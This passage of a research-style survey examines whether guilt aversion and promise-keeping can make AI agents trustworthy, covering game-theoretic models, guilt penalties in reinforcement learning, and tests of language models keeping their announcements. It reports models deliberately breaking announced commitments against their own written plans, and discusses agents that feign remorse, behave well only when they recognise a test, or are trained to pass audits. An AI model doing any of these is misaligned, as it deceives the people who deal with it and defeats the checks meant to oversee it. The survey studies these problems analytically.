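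The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that emotions can do the same job. A victim who couldn't bear to break her word wouldn't need to confess to anything, as long as the kidnapper could tell this about her. Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason* that the theory treats emotions as commitment devices, which hold people to actions they would abandon if they acted on calculation. Guilt stops them from cheating when they would gain by it, and anger makes them punish cheats even when they don't benefit from doing so. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* gives an example of each. Two purely rational people would never open a restaurant together, because each would expect the other to cheat. A purely rational farmer couldn't keep his neighbour's cattle out of his wheat, because the neighbour would know that he wouldn't waste money on going to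 court.

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, compares a conscience to a blush. Blushing is embarrassing when it gives away a lie, but people find it easier to trust someone they know blushes when they lie. This is an advantage only if others can see the blush and liars can't suppress it.

### Visible and hidden consciences

Suppose a share *s* of trustees are guilt-prone, meaning they cooperate whenever someone trusts them, and the rest are selfish. If trusters can see who is guilt-prone, they trust only those trustees, who earn 10 while the selfish earn 5. Visibly guilt-prone trustees therefore earn 5 more, even though guilt stops them from ever taking the 14 they could get by betraying trust.

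If trusters can't tell the types apart, trusting is worth 10*s* to them, so they trust only when *s* exceeds one half. They then trust everyone, and selfish trustees earn 14 while guilt-prone ones earn 10. When *s* is below one half, trusters stay out and both types earn 5.

The type that earns more may also become more common, because people imitate it or because companies copy the agents that make the most money. A guilt-prone majority would then shrink until *s* reached one half and trust collapsed. After that, the two types would earn the same except when a truster trusted someone by mistake. A selfish trustee gains more from such a mistake, so the guilt-prone share would keep falling.

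Selfish trustees can also weaken the guilt of the others. If everyone knows *s*, a guilt-averse trustee knows that the truster puts his chance of cooperating at no more than *s*. With a θ of 0.5 and an *s* of 0.9, taking is worth 14 − 4.5 = 9.5 to him, so he cooperates. If *s* falls to 0.7, taking is worth 10.5, so he takes. Selfish trustees don't have this effect on a trustee who minds breaking his word, because they don't change what he promised.

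Guilt-prone trustees can earn more than selfish ones even when trusters have imperfect information. A sign, such as a blush or an audit result, might identify either type correctly with probability *q*. If trusters trust only those it identifies as guilt-prone, a guilt-prone trustee earns 10*q* + 5(1 − *q*) on average, and a selfish one earns 14(1 − *q*) + 5*q*. The guilt-prone trustee earns more when *q* is above 9/14, or about 64%.

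| What trusters can see | Guilt-prone trustee earns | Selfish trustee earns |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's type | 10 | 5 |
| Nobody's type, *s* above one half | 10 | 14 |
| Nobody's type, *s* below one half | 5 | 5 |
| A sign that is right 80% of the time, *s* between 20% and 80% | 9 | 6.8 |

In the last row, trusters would ignore the sign if *s* were outside that range. Below 20%, most trustees with the good sign are selfish, so trusters stay out. Above 80%, even most trustees with the bad sign are guilt-prone, so trusters trust everyone and selfish trustees earn more again. A few guilt-prone newcomers therefore can't establish themselves among selfish trustees, and a population that starts within the range would settle at about 80% guilt-prone. Frank's book reaches a similar mixture by assuming that people can pay to scrutinise a partner. They stop doing so when nearly everyone is honest,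 so some cheats survive.

### Which preferences survive

In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari set out a general way to study such questions, which economists call the indirect evolutionary approach. In this approach, players' preferences determine their choices, those choices determine everyone's material payoffs, and the preferences that bring higher material payoffs spread.

In 2007, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya applied this approach to players who meet at random. They found that when players can see each other's preferences, only efficient outcomes are stable, which rules out mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma. When they can't, the stable outcomes are Nash equilibria of the game with material payoffs, as if everyone were selfish.

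They also found that even a tiny chance of seeing an opponent's preferences can destabilise an equilibrium such as mutual defection. A few newcomers who defect as usual, but cooperate when they recognise each other, would earn slightly more than everyone else. But Pardo (2017) showed in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* that the old equilibrium survives if each signal reveals almost nothing about an opponent's preferences, however often players receive one. An occasional thorough inspection of an AI agent might therefore build more trust than constant vague assurances.

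Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, looked for conditions that hold across many games and studied how the distribution of preferences changes over time. In a companion paper, *What to Maximize If You Must*, they found that in almost every game a player gains from some distortion of his preferences if the other players can see it.

A motive against one's own interest can pay even when it is unkind. Suppose a proposer offers a split of 10 dollars, and both players get nothing if the responder refuses. A responder who everyone knows will refuse anything below 8 gets 8, because a proposer who wants money would rather keep 2 than nothing. This commitment moves money from the proposer to the responder without creating any value. A company that chose its agent's motives purely for profit might want the agent to be stubborn when bargaining and conscientious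 only when it needed people's trust.

Letting people choose their partners helps a trustee with a visible conscience, since a truster will pick him over a selfish one. But partner choice doesn't ensure that generous motives win. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) models populations in which no two players could both do better by leaving their partners for each other. Neither selfish preferences nor efficient ones, which favour the highest joint payoff, always prevail there. An agent that cared only about the joint payoff would give up 4 units of its own payoff whenever this brought its partner 5, however badly the partner had behaved.

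Ross and Dumouchel (2004) argue in *Emotions as strategic signals* that Frank's theory also has a philosophical weakness, because it relies on David Gauthier's idea of constrained maximisation. On this idea, people adopt a disposition to cooperate with others who share it, and then act on it even when defecting would serve them better. Ross and Dumouchel regard the existing criticisms of the idea as devastating. Roughly, someone who can reason her way into such a disposition can also reason her way out of it once the other person has cooperated. This objection is weaker for an AI agent, because its developer installs the motive beforehand and the agent may be unable to remove it. The developer or principal might still be able to remove it, so anyone deciding whether to trust the agent must also consider their incentives.

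### Guilt as penance

Computer scientists have studied whether guilt would survive in populations of very simple programs. In *Guilt for Non-Humans* (2016), Pereira, Han and colleagues predicted that guilt would spread and speed up cooperation, partly because an agent's promises are more trustworthy if others know it is prone to guilt. Their later models support a narrower conclusion.

*Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2017) models pairs of agents that play a prisoner's dilemma for a fixed number of rounds, Ω. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1, which sets the unit, and raises its partner's by *b*. Defecting changes neither payoff. Guilt is a counter that rises by one whenever the agent does something it considers wrong. When the counter reaches a threshold, the agent can lower it by taking a loss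 of γ, the guilt cost. In the main version, some agents take this loss after their first wrong action and others never do.

Two of the five strategies always cooperate and differ only in whether they have a capacity for guilt, which they never use. Guiltless defectors always defect and never lose any payoff to guilt. Unreformed defectors lose γ after each defection but keep defecting. Penitents defect once, lose γ, and cooperate from then on.

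In the first version of the model, agents feel guilty whenever they defect. Over ten rounds with *b* = 2, a penitent that meets a guiltless defector loses 9 + γ while the defector gains 18. Two penitents earn 9 − γ each, and two guiltless defectors earn nothing. An agent does better as a guiltless defector against either type, so guiltless defectors take over at any value of γ.

In the second version, an agent feels guilty only if its partner cooperated or also did penance. A penitent now goes on defecting against a guiltless defector, and both earn nothing. Penitents have the advantage over both kinds of defector when

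1 < γ < (Ω − 1)(*b* − 1)

With ten rounds and *b* = 2, γ must be between 1 and 9. Above the upper limit, penance reduces an agent's payoff more than the later cooperation raises it. Below the lower limit, unreformed defectors exploit penitents by doing penance after each offence and then repeating it, because penance reduces their payoff less than cooperating would. The range shrinks if agents commit several wrongs before they start doing penance. If they start only with the sixth, the upper limit falls from 9 to 4.

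These limits come from comparing strategies two at a time. When all five compete, penitents are most common only when γ is between about 1 and 1.5 for *b* = 2, and between about 1 and 5 for *b* = 4. If penance costs more than 1, unconditional cooperators have an advantage over penitents, and guiltless defectors can then exploit the cooperators.

Agents in that model could notice a partner's guilt without losing any payoff. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, added a social cost, γₛ, for observing it. In their model, social guilt, which depends on whether the partner feels guilty too, competes with non-social guilt, which doesn't. The six strategies are unconditional cooperators, guiltless defectors, and social and non-social versions of the penitent defector and the unreformed defector.

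A social penitent loses γₛ once when it meets another social penitent, but in every round against a guiltless defector. It has the advantage over guiltless defectors when γ + (Ω + 1)γₛ is less than (Ω − 1)(*b* − 1). With ten rounds (Ω = 10), *b* = 2 and γ = 1.2, γₛ must be below about 0.7.

Social guilt can be displaced even when it meets this condition. Non-social penitents do better than social ones because they don't give up any payoff to observe their partners. But non-social penitents cooperate with anyone, so guiltless defectors displace them, and social penitents can then displace the defectors. The cycle resembles the trust game in which checking lowers a player's payoff and players stop checking once most partners are honest.

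The outcome also depends on who meets whom. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2025), the journal version of the study, reports these results for ten-round games:

| Population | Social guilt | Non-social guilt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 agents, all of whom meet | Survives if observing is cheap, and does best when γ is about 1 | Dies out |
| 900 agents on a grid, with four neighbours each | Dominates for γ from about 1 to 8 if *b* = 2 and observing is cheap | Sometimes survives in small numbers |
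| 1,000 agents on a network with a few highly connected hubs | Much as on the grid if *b* = 2 | Becomes common if *b* = 4 |

On the grid and the network, agents play only with their neighbours and tend to copy the successful ones. Penitents and cooperators therefore form clusters, where defectors find fewer victims. Some of the extra cooperation comes from this clustering rather than from guilt. When *b* was 4, unconditional cooperators dominated the grid over a wide range of costs. The clusters protect agents only if they keep the same neighbours, so an agent that deals with a stream of strangers would not have this protection.

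### Sincere apologies and fake ones

Agents in those models defect on purpose at first. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, study agents that mean to cooperate but sometimes defect by mistake. In each round, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. In their main simulations, an encounter lasts 20 rounds on average, and agents do the opposite of what they intended 1% of the time.

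Some agents always cooperate and some always defect. Grim triggers cooperate until their partner defects, then defect for good, so one accidental defection ends mutual cooperation for the rest of the encounter. Guilt-prone agents behave like grim triggers, except that they apologise after defecting and forgive partners who apologise. Fakers always defect and then apologise, and their apologies work with probability *p*.

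Attaching a penalty to apologies can protect guilt-prone agents even if fakers face the same penalty, because a sincere apology leads to many rounds of cooperation while a fake one gives only another chance to cheat. If fakers always succeeded, they would earn 3 a round minus the penalty, compared with about 2 for guilt-prone agents among themselves, so the penalty would have to be at least about 1. A smaller penalty is enough if partners sometimes see through fake apologies, because a faker whose apology fails can't cheat that partner again.

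A guilt-prone population can resist fakers under many combinations of price and *p*. But a population of defectors can always resist guilt-prone agents, so the outcome depends on the starting mix. Rosenstock and O'Connor ran 10,000 simulations to see how often guilt became common. It did so most often at a price of 0.4 when fake apologies worked 95% of the time, and at 0.2 when they worked 90% of the time. When fake apologies worked less often than that, putting a price on apologies made guilt less likely to spread. Guilt also spread more often when the price was higher for fakers than for sincere apologisers, as it might be if partners demanded more from someone who seemed insincere.

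The guilt-prone strategy combines apologising with forgiving, and Rosenstock and O'Connor acknowledge that they don't explain how the two became linked. This gap matters less for software, because a developer could build in both.

### How far the population models apply

Guilt in these models is penance after a wrong, whereas guilt aversion affects the choice beforehand. The simulated agents have no second-order beliefs, so β and τ play no part, and nobody could manipulate the agents by overstating their own expectations. Penance also reduces the material payoff that determines whether the agents survive, whereas a guilt-averse trustee who cooperates has no penance to do.

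Penance is worthwhile only because it restores cooperation in later rounds. In Pereira and colleagues' model with a single round, γ would have to be both above 1 and below 0, which is impossible. These results therefore don't support building guilt into an agent for one-off deals with strangers. The danger of feeling guilty towards everybody does seem to carry over. The original guilt formula doesn't depend on the partner's behavior, so an agent that used it could keep giving to a partner who gave nothing back.

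The results also depend on which strategies the researchers included. Neither Pereira and colleagues nor Cimpeanu and colleagues include a guiltless agent that cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. Two such agents would earn 10 each over ten rounds with *b* = 2, compared with 9 − γ for two penitents, and a guiltless defector could cheat them only once. Social guilt may have done well mainly because no other strategy made cooperation depend on how the partner behaved. Rosenstock and O'Connor do include a guiltless conditional strategy, the grim trigger. It helped guilt-prone agents by punishing defectors and fakers when apologizing reduced the apologizer's payoff only slightly, but replaced guilt-prone agents more often when the reduction was large.

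Rosenstock told Science News, in *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?*, that simulations rest on many assumptions, so a single study can't support strong conclusions. She sees the 2025 study as mapping where guilt could and couldn't survive. The study assumes that none of the six strategies can display guilt without incurring a penalty, which matters especially for AI agents.

### Whether software can prove its motives

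Rosenstock also asked what would count as a verifiable cost for an AI, apart from money. A chatbot loses nothing by apologising, and if nobody can inspect its inner workings, a misaligned one could feign remorse and offend again. An agent could instead pay its victim from an account that its principal funds. But a payment large enough to make cheating unprofitable would also deter a selfish agent, so it would substitute for a conscience rather than prove that the agent had one.

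A truster may be able to read an agent's motives in its code, which she can't do with a person. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that reading code can make cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, so neither player can gain by switching to a program that cheats. Similarly, if an agent's guilt penalty θ were set in a short program, a truster could read it and work out what the agent would do. She would still need evidence that the agent was running that code. Even that wouldn't be enough for a language model, because its motives depend on billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret.

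Auditors could run copies of such a model through thousands of trust games, including some with high stakes and some where cheating appeared undetectable. This would test the model far more thoroughly than anyone could test a person. In the trust game above, the audit would need to classify agents correctly only about 64% of the time for a conscience to pay. But developers who profit from selfish agents would have a reason to train them to pass, which would make the audit less accurate. An agent might also behave well only when it recognised a test, or its principal might give it new instructions after the audit.

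A public record shows how an agent behaves in real deals, and it can expose cheating that no single truster could prove. In the trust game, bad luck leaves a truster with nothing one time in six, so an honest trustee would leave five trusters in a row with nothing only about once in 7,776 tries. This works only if trusters report their results honestly and the agent can't change its name, and current registries of AI agents guarantee neither. A good record also wouldn't prove that an agent had a conscience, because a selfish agent that wanted future business might behave just as well until it planned to leave.

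## Guilt as a penalty in reinforcement learning

A developer can give a learning agent something like guilt by changing the reward it learns from. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and gradually favours the actions that brought higher rewards. Reward shaping means adding a term to this reward to steer what the program learns.

Developers often use shaping only to speed up learning. A program learning to escape a maze might gain a point for each step towards the exit and lose one for each step back. These points cancel out if it wanders in a circle, so they don't change which route is best. A guilt penalty, by contrast, has to change which action is best, because a trustee rewarded only with its own payoff does best by taking, however quickly it learns.

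### An agent that estimates expectations

The agent in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, by Dung Nguyen and colleagues, appears to be the first to learn from a guilt penalty based on what its partner expects. It plays the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. One version has these payoffs:

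| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts stag | 40 each | Agent 0, partner 30 |
| Agent hunts hare | Agent 30, partner 0 | 20 each |

It is an equilibrium for both agents to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. A selfish agent hunts stag only if it thinks its partner is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

The agent keeps a first-order belief, which is the probability that its partner will hunt stag. It also keeps β, its estimate of how likely the partner thinks it is that the agent will hunt stag. (Nguyen and colleagues count from zero, so they call β a first-order belief.) A third number measures its confidence in its own predictions. After each game, the agent does the following:

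1. It predicts what a selfish partner would do, given β.
2. It compares the prediction with what the partner did. Its new confidence is 1 − λ times the old one, plus λ if the prediction was right, where λ is a learning rate.
3. It moves its first-order belief towards the prediction, by a fraction equal to its confidence.
4. It moves β towards 1 if it hunted stag itself, or towards 0 if it hunted hare, by the same fraction.
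5. It uses both beliefs to estimate the payoff its partner expected (τ), and subtracts θ from its own reward for each unit by which the partner's payoff fell short.

Suppose the first-order belief is 0.6, β is 0.7, confidence is 0.5 and λ is 0.2. A selfish partner would expect 28 from stag and 27 from hare, so the agent predicts stag. If both hunt stag, the agent's confidence rises to 0.6, its first-order belief to 0.84 and β to 0.88. It then estimates that the partner expected about 34. The partner received 40, so the penalty is zero.

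If the agent hunts hare while its partner hunts stag, β falls to 0.28 before the agent calculates the penalty, so τ is only about 13 and the penalty is 13θ. In Battigalli and Dufwenberg's formula, τ is what the partner expected before play, which is 27.6 here, so the penalty would be more than twice as large. Updating β first therefore lets the agent's betrayal reduce the penalty for that betrayal. In the trust game, a trustee that updated β first, with a confidence of 0.6, would need a θ two and a half times as large to stop it from taking.

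The third step is also odd, because it moves the agent's belief towards the prediction even when the prediction was wrong. If the partner in the example had hunted hare, the agent's confidence would have fallen to 0.4, but its belief that the partner hunts stag would have risen from 0.6 to 0.76. This may be a mistake in how the paper states the rule.

In these steps, the agent infers what its partner expects from its own conduct and from how well it can predict the partner. It doesn't use anything the partner says, so in this design a partner can't raise τ just by claiming to expect more.

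The learning rule is conventional. The agent stores a value for each option, and each time it chooses an option, it moves that option's value part of the way towards a target. The target is the reward minus the guilt penalty, plus a discounted estimate of the best material payoff available next time. In larger games, where the agent must choose a sequence of moves, neural networks replace the stored values and are trained on the same penalised reward.

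### How guilt removes an equilibrium

Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the penalty is strong enough, the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises is for both to hunt stag. Their proof treats τ as fixed.

Suppose the partner hunts hare. If the agent also hunts hare, each gets 20. If the agent hunts stag, it gets nothing and the partner gets 30. Hunting stag lowers the agent's payoff by 20 but may reduce the partner's disappointment.

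- If the partner expects more than 30, hunting stag reduces the shortfall by 10. The agent prefers it when 10θ exceeds 20, so θ must be above 2.
- If the partner expects 25, hunting stag removes a shortfall of 5, so θ must be above 4.
- If the partner expects 20 or less, it isn't disappointed either way, and both hunting hare remains an equilibrium however large θ is.

Guilt doesn't disturb the stag equilibrium, because an agent that left it would lower both agents' payoffs. But guilt can't help much if the agents' expectations start too low. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents would then have to raise those expectations during training.

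The proof also shows that this much guilt can be wasteful. The agent must be willing to give up 20 so that a partner who hunts hare gets 10 more, which lowers their combined payoff from 40 to 30.

A simpler reward avoids this. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, reward an agent with 1 − α times its own payoff plus α times its partner's. They mostly keep α at one half or below, so that the agent gives up some of its own payoff only when the total rises. With the payoffs above and an α of one half, an agent hunts stag if it thinks the chance of its partner doing so is above one sixth, whereas a selfish agent needs that chance to be above two thirds. If its partner were certain to hunt hare, an agent would hunt stag only if α were above two thirds.

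Peysakhovich and Lerer found that making just one of two agents prosocial could lead both to the better equilibrium. They also warned that a partner may exploit such an agent in games that reward betrayal, and that the agent would do better playing selfishly if its partner can't learn to hunt stag. The second warning also applies to a guilt-averse agent with a high θ.

### What the experiments tested

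In the first experiment, Nguyen and colleagues used the payoffs above and set θ to 200. They compared their agent with a guilt-averse agent that never updated β, starting each pair from many probabilities of hunting stag. After 500 steps, the agents that updated β cooperated more, especially when they had started with low probabilities. Both kinds of agent were guilt-averse, so the experiment shows that updating β increased cooperation but doesn't test whether guilt aversion did.

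A θ of 200 is also a hundred times the lower threshold in the proof. Suppose an agent's first-order belief and β are both fixed at 1%. Its partner then expects about 20. If the agent hunts hare, it runs a 1% risk of leaving its partner with nothing and incurring a penalty of nearly 4,000, so the expected penalty is about 40. That exceeds the 20 it would lose by hunting stag alone. An agent this sensitive hunts stag even when both beliefs are very low, so the experiment provides little evidence about moderate guilt.

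The second experiment was a tournament with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 1 instead of 40, 30, 20 and 0. The agents met in random pairs for 5,000 rounds. Groups of only guilt-averse agents earned more than groups of "Pavlov" agents, which become more likely to hunt stag after both players make the same choice and less likely after they make different choices. Adding one guilt-averse agent to a small Pavlov group also raised earnings. In larger groups, agents that modelled their partners' beliefs but had no guilt penalty learned to cooperate much more slowly than guilt-averse ones, which is better evidence that the penalty itself matters.

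In the third experiment, two agents moved around a grid of 16 squares and had to reach either the stag together or a hare separately. Selfish agents didn't learn to cooperate. When the agents started near the stag, guilt-averse agents did about as well as agents that disliked unequal rewards. When they started near the hares, the guilt-averse agents learned to cooperate faster, and those that updated β learned fastest.

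Nguyen and colleagues also added guilt to an existing learning method in a game where agents can collect small treasures alone or attack a dangerous beast together for a much larger reward. Agents with guilt learned sooner to attack together. The method also worked with four agents, each of which had to track what every other agent believed about everyone.

In all these games, the agents are told afterwards whether the other agent's strategy was cooperative. In the game with the beast, for example, an agent counts as cooperative if it attacked at least once. Cooperation would be easy to observe in the trust game, where the trustee sees whether the truster trusted him. In longer dealings, the two sides may disagree about whether someone cooperated, and a program would have to judge this for itself.

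In every experiment, the partners are copies of the agent, Pavlov agents or other learners, and none is designed to exploit guilt. The Stag Hunt also gives them little reason to do so, because a player who betrays a stag hunter gets 30 instead of 40, whereas a trustee who betrays a truster gets 14 instead of 10. The experiments therefore show that guilt can help agents coordinate on an outcome they both prefer, but not whether it would stop an agent from cheating when cheating would earn it a higher reward.

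An obvious next step would be to test a guilt-averse learner against more demanding opponents, such as the exploitative agents in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025). The paper studies language-model agents that learn to influence how their partners learn, either to exploit them or to bring about cooperation. When two ordinary learners played its Stag Hunt, they settled on hare in 90% of runs. An agent that could influence its partner's learning helped to solve this problem without any guilt.

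### A penalty set from human data

Nguyen and colleagues chose θ by hand. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to derive the size of the penalty from public data on 40 human participants. The participants chose between a safe payment and a lottery with two equally likely outcomes, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for a partner too. In other rounds, the partner chose for both. Every few rounds, participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100.

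Mehta and Shah estimated that a partner's bad outcome reduced a participant's happiness by 1.118 points more when the participant had made the choice than when the partner had. They used this difference as the weight on a guilt penalty when training pairs of agents to play a similar game, in which the agents took turns choosing for both. An agent that chose the lottery lost reward whenever its partner received less than the lottery's average value, in proportion to the shortfall.

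With a typical gap of 15 points between the average and either outcome, the penalty is 1.118 × 15 in half of cases, or about 8.4 on average. The agent should therefore choose the lottery only when it pays at least 8.4 more on average than the safe option. Mehta and Shah compared this weight with three others:

| Weight on the penalty | Share of safe choices | Group return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 | 22.7 |
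| 0.5 | 0.150 | 20.4 |
| 1 | 0.398 | 20.1 |
| 1.118 | 0.459 | 18.4 |
| People choosing for themselves and a partner | 0.484 | not reported |

The agents with the human-derived weight behaved most like people but earned the least. Group return was 19% lower than without a penalty, although the two agents' earnings were more equal. The guilt formula predicts this kind of excessive caution when someone chooses a gamble for another person.

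The match with people is weak evidence that the weight measures human guilt. The estimate of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39 and a *p*-value of 0.44, so the data are compatible with strong guilt, no guilt or the reverse of guilt. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the result isn't significant and treat it as a starting estimate. They trained each version with only one random seed, so some of the differences between neighbouring weights could be due to chance.

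The estimate is also in the wrong units. It measures points of happiness per bad outcome, but the penalty's weight should be in units of reward per unit of shortfall. If participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same feelings would have given a weight of about 0.11, and the agents would probably have behaved much like selfish ones. Mehta and Shah argue that the match comes from using human data and not just from a larger penalty, but in their results the share of safe choices rises with every increase in the weight. A weight slightly above 1.118, from any source, might have matched people even better.

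The penalty also isn't guilt aversion in the economists' sense. Its benchmark is the lottery's average value, so the agent needs no β, and the penalty is the same whether the partner expected to win or expected the worst. The fixed benchmark prevents a partner from increasing the penalty by exaggerating its expectations. But the game contains no temptation to cheat, since both players receive either the same safe payment or separate draws from the same lottery.

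### Inequality, predictability and norms

A more established reward term penalises inequality. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), subtract one penalty from an agent's reward when it has recently earned less than others and another when it has earned more. They loosely call the second penalty guilt, but it depends only on what everyone has recently earned. An agent can therefore calculate it without modelling anyone's beliefs, provided it can see the others' rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) aims to remove the need to see those rewards. Equal rewards are also a questionable target when agents have different roles or opportunities, a problem that *Fairness over Equality* (2026) tries to correct.

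Hughes and colleagues tested their penalties on groups of five agents. In one game, apples grow only if somebody spends time cleaning a polluted water supply, and everyone would rather pick apples while others clean. When all five agents disliked being ahead, two of them regularly cleaned and the group did well. But this worked only if most of the group shared the motive, so Hughes and colleagues conclude that their guilty agents "are quite exploitable". In a second game, where agents had to avoid overharvesting, a single agent that disliked being *behind* could sustain cooperation by fining the others, though the fines used up much of what the group gained. Envy therefore depended less than guilt on having considerate partners.

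*ELIGN* (2022) comes closer to rewarding an agent for meeting expectations. Each agent predicts what a nearby agent expects it to do, and earns a bonus for doing it. This helps teams divide up work, because an agent can leave a task to a teammate who is predictably heading for it. But the bonus rewards predictability rather than consideration, so a trustee with this motive in the trust game would gain from taking whenever the truster expected him to take.

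Other researchers reward language models for following a norm. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where defecting against a cooperator earns 4 points instead of 3. The model lost 3 points if it defected against a partner that had cooperated in the previous round. It learned to almost never do this, even though the prompt told it to seek the highest score. In later tests it mostly defected after its partner defected, so it could stop cooperating with a partner that exploited it. The original guilt formula has no condition about the partner's previous move.

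The model's behaviour carried over to four other games with new names for the actions. But when Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two original names, it behaved worse, which suggests that it had partly learned to prefer a particular word. Its choices also became closer to random when the prompt didn't state the payoffs. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that the test games were too similar to the training game to show that the model had learned a general principle.

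Newer work gives some support for wider effects. *Pedagogical Games* (2026) reports that moral rewards in games described only by numbers reduced a language model's harmful actions in unrelated settings by up to 35%, but only after training on repeated games in which a group contributes to a common good. Two-player reciprocity games, the kind Tennant and colleagues used, didn't have this effect. A developer who trained guilt into a model using only trust games might therefore get an agent that behaves well in few other settings.

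A belief-dependent motive is harder to train because the model must also act consistently on its beliefs. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples calculated from a utility function with a moral term. The resulting agent's choices mostly, but not always, fitted its stated beliefs. A guilt-averse model with the same fault could correctly estimate what its partner expected and still take the money.

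Researchers have done less work on penalties for breaking promises. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) studies learning agents that negotiate through commitments, but there seems to be no published experiment that trains an agent with a fixed penalty, *c*, for breaking its word. The training partners would matter in such an experiment, because if they trusted the agent whether or not it promised, it could learn to avoid the penalty by never promising anything. Partners that dealt only with agents that promised to cooperate would prevent this.

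## Whether language models keep promises and respond to expectations

Language models learn from human writing, so they may have picked up something like promise-keeping or guilt aversion without being trained to. Several groups have tested whether models keep promises, with mostly discouraging results. Hardly anyone has tested whether models respond to what a partner expects.

### Announcements in one-shot games

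In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test nine language models in six single-round games. In each scenario, a model reads the rules, an action it has supposedly announced, and the other players' announcements. It then chooses its action in private and can contradict its announcement without penalty.

In one game, each player has five tokens and can put any number into a pool, which grows by half before everyone shares it equally. With three players, each contributed token gives every player half a token, including the contributor. A model that promises to contribute all five tokens but contributes none ends up with 2.5 more tokens than if it had kept its promise, and each of the others ends up with 2.5 fewer.

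On average, the models contradicted their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. Shi and colleagues sorted these deviations into four kinds, assuming that everyone else did what they had announced. The last column shows how often models made each kind of deviation when it was possible.

| Deviation | Model's own payoff | Result for the group | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Higher | No worse | 72.9% |
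| Selfish | Higher | Worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | No higher | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | No higher | No better | 19.3% |

The models took gains that hurt the group about half as often as gains that didn't. They differed most in the contribution game, where every profitable deviation hurts the other players, much as taking does in the trust game.

| Model | Contradicted its announcement, all games | Contributed less than announced, three players |
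|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 83% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 83% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.9% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% | 42% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% | 83% |
| GPT-5-nano | 55.5% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54.0% | 36% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 0% |

An agent that ignored its own announcements would contradict them 67% of the time on average, even if it always chose the most generous action. The researchers gave each model every possible announcement equally often, so such an agent would contradict its announcement half the time in the three games with two actions and five times in six in the three games with six actions. GPT-5-mini's rate is what we would expect if its announcements did not affect its choices. The average model was only about 15% of the way from ignoring its announcements to always keeping them.

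Qwen3-30B looks like an exception in a game where the group's reward depends on whichever member makes the least effort. It usually stuck to the effort it had announced, even when changing it would have benefited everyone. However, it may have been repeating a number from the prompt. In a game about whether to go to a crowded bar, where the choice is a word instead of a number, it contradicted its announcement at least 75% of the time.

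Deviations classed as harmless can also cause harm when more than one player makes them. In the volunteer game, a volunteer gets 0 and everyone else gets 1, but all players get −5 if nobody volunteers. If only two players have announced that they will volunteer, either could withdraw and gain 1 at nobody's expense, so Shi and colleagues would count this as win-win. But if both withdraw for that reason, everyone gets −5.

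The design makes promise-breaking easy in two ways. First, the researchers assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same choices. The models had therefore made no promises themselves, and were closer to Vanberg's dictators, who often ignored promises that somebody else had made. Second, the researchers instructed each model to maximise its payout, so a model that kept a promise at the expense of its payout would have been disobeying them. The results show what these models do when a principal asks for the highest payoff and doesn't mention promises. Many companies might well instruct their agents that way, but the design is a poor test of whether a model has any inclination to keep its promises.

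Shi and colleagues also used GPT-5.1 to review the models' explanations in 20,428 cases where the models had contradicted an announcement. Most explanations showed little or no awareness of the contradiction. But the prompt called for only brief reasoning, so a model could have noticed the contradiction without mentioning it.

### Promises that models make themselves

A follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), deals with the first of these problems. Groups of five models played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, made its own public announcement, and then acted. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others.

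How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game. When playing with copies of itself, GPT-5.2 broke its word between 15.3% and 96.7% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 between 0% and 61.9%, and Llama-4-Maverick between 10.2% and 98.6%. Claude's 0% came from the game that rewards the lowest effort, where a player can only lose by departing from a level that everyone has announced. The result is therefore weak evidence of how Claude would behave when it could gain by breaking its word.

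In the games where the models broke their word most often, over 90% of the broken announcements contradicted a private plan the model had already written. This is hard to reconcile with the unawareness found in the earlier study, unless awareness depends on how the models are asked. The planning prompt had the model state separately what it would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

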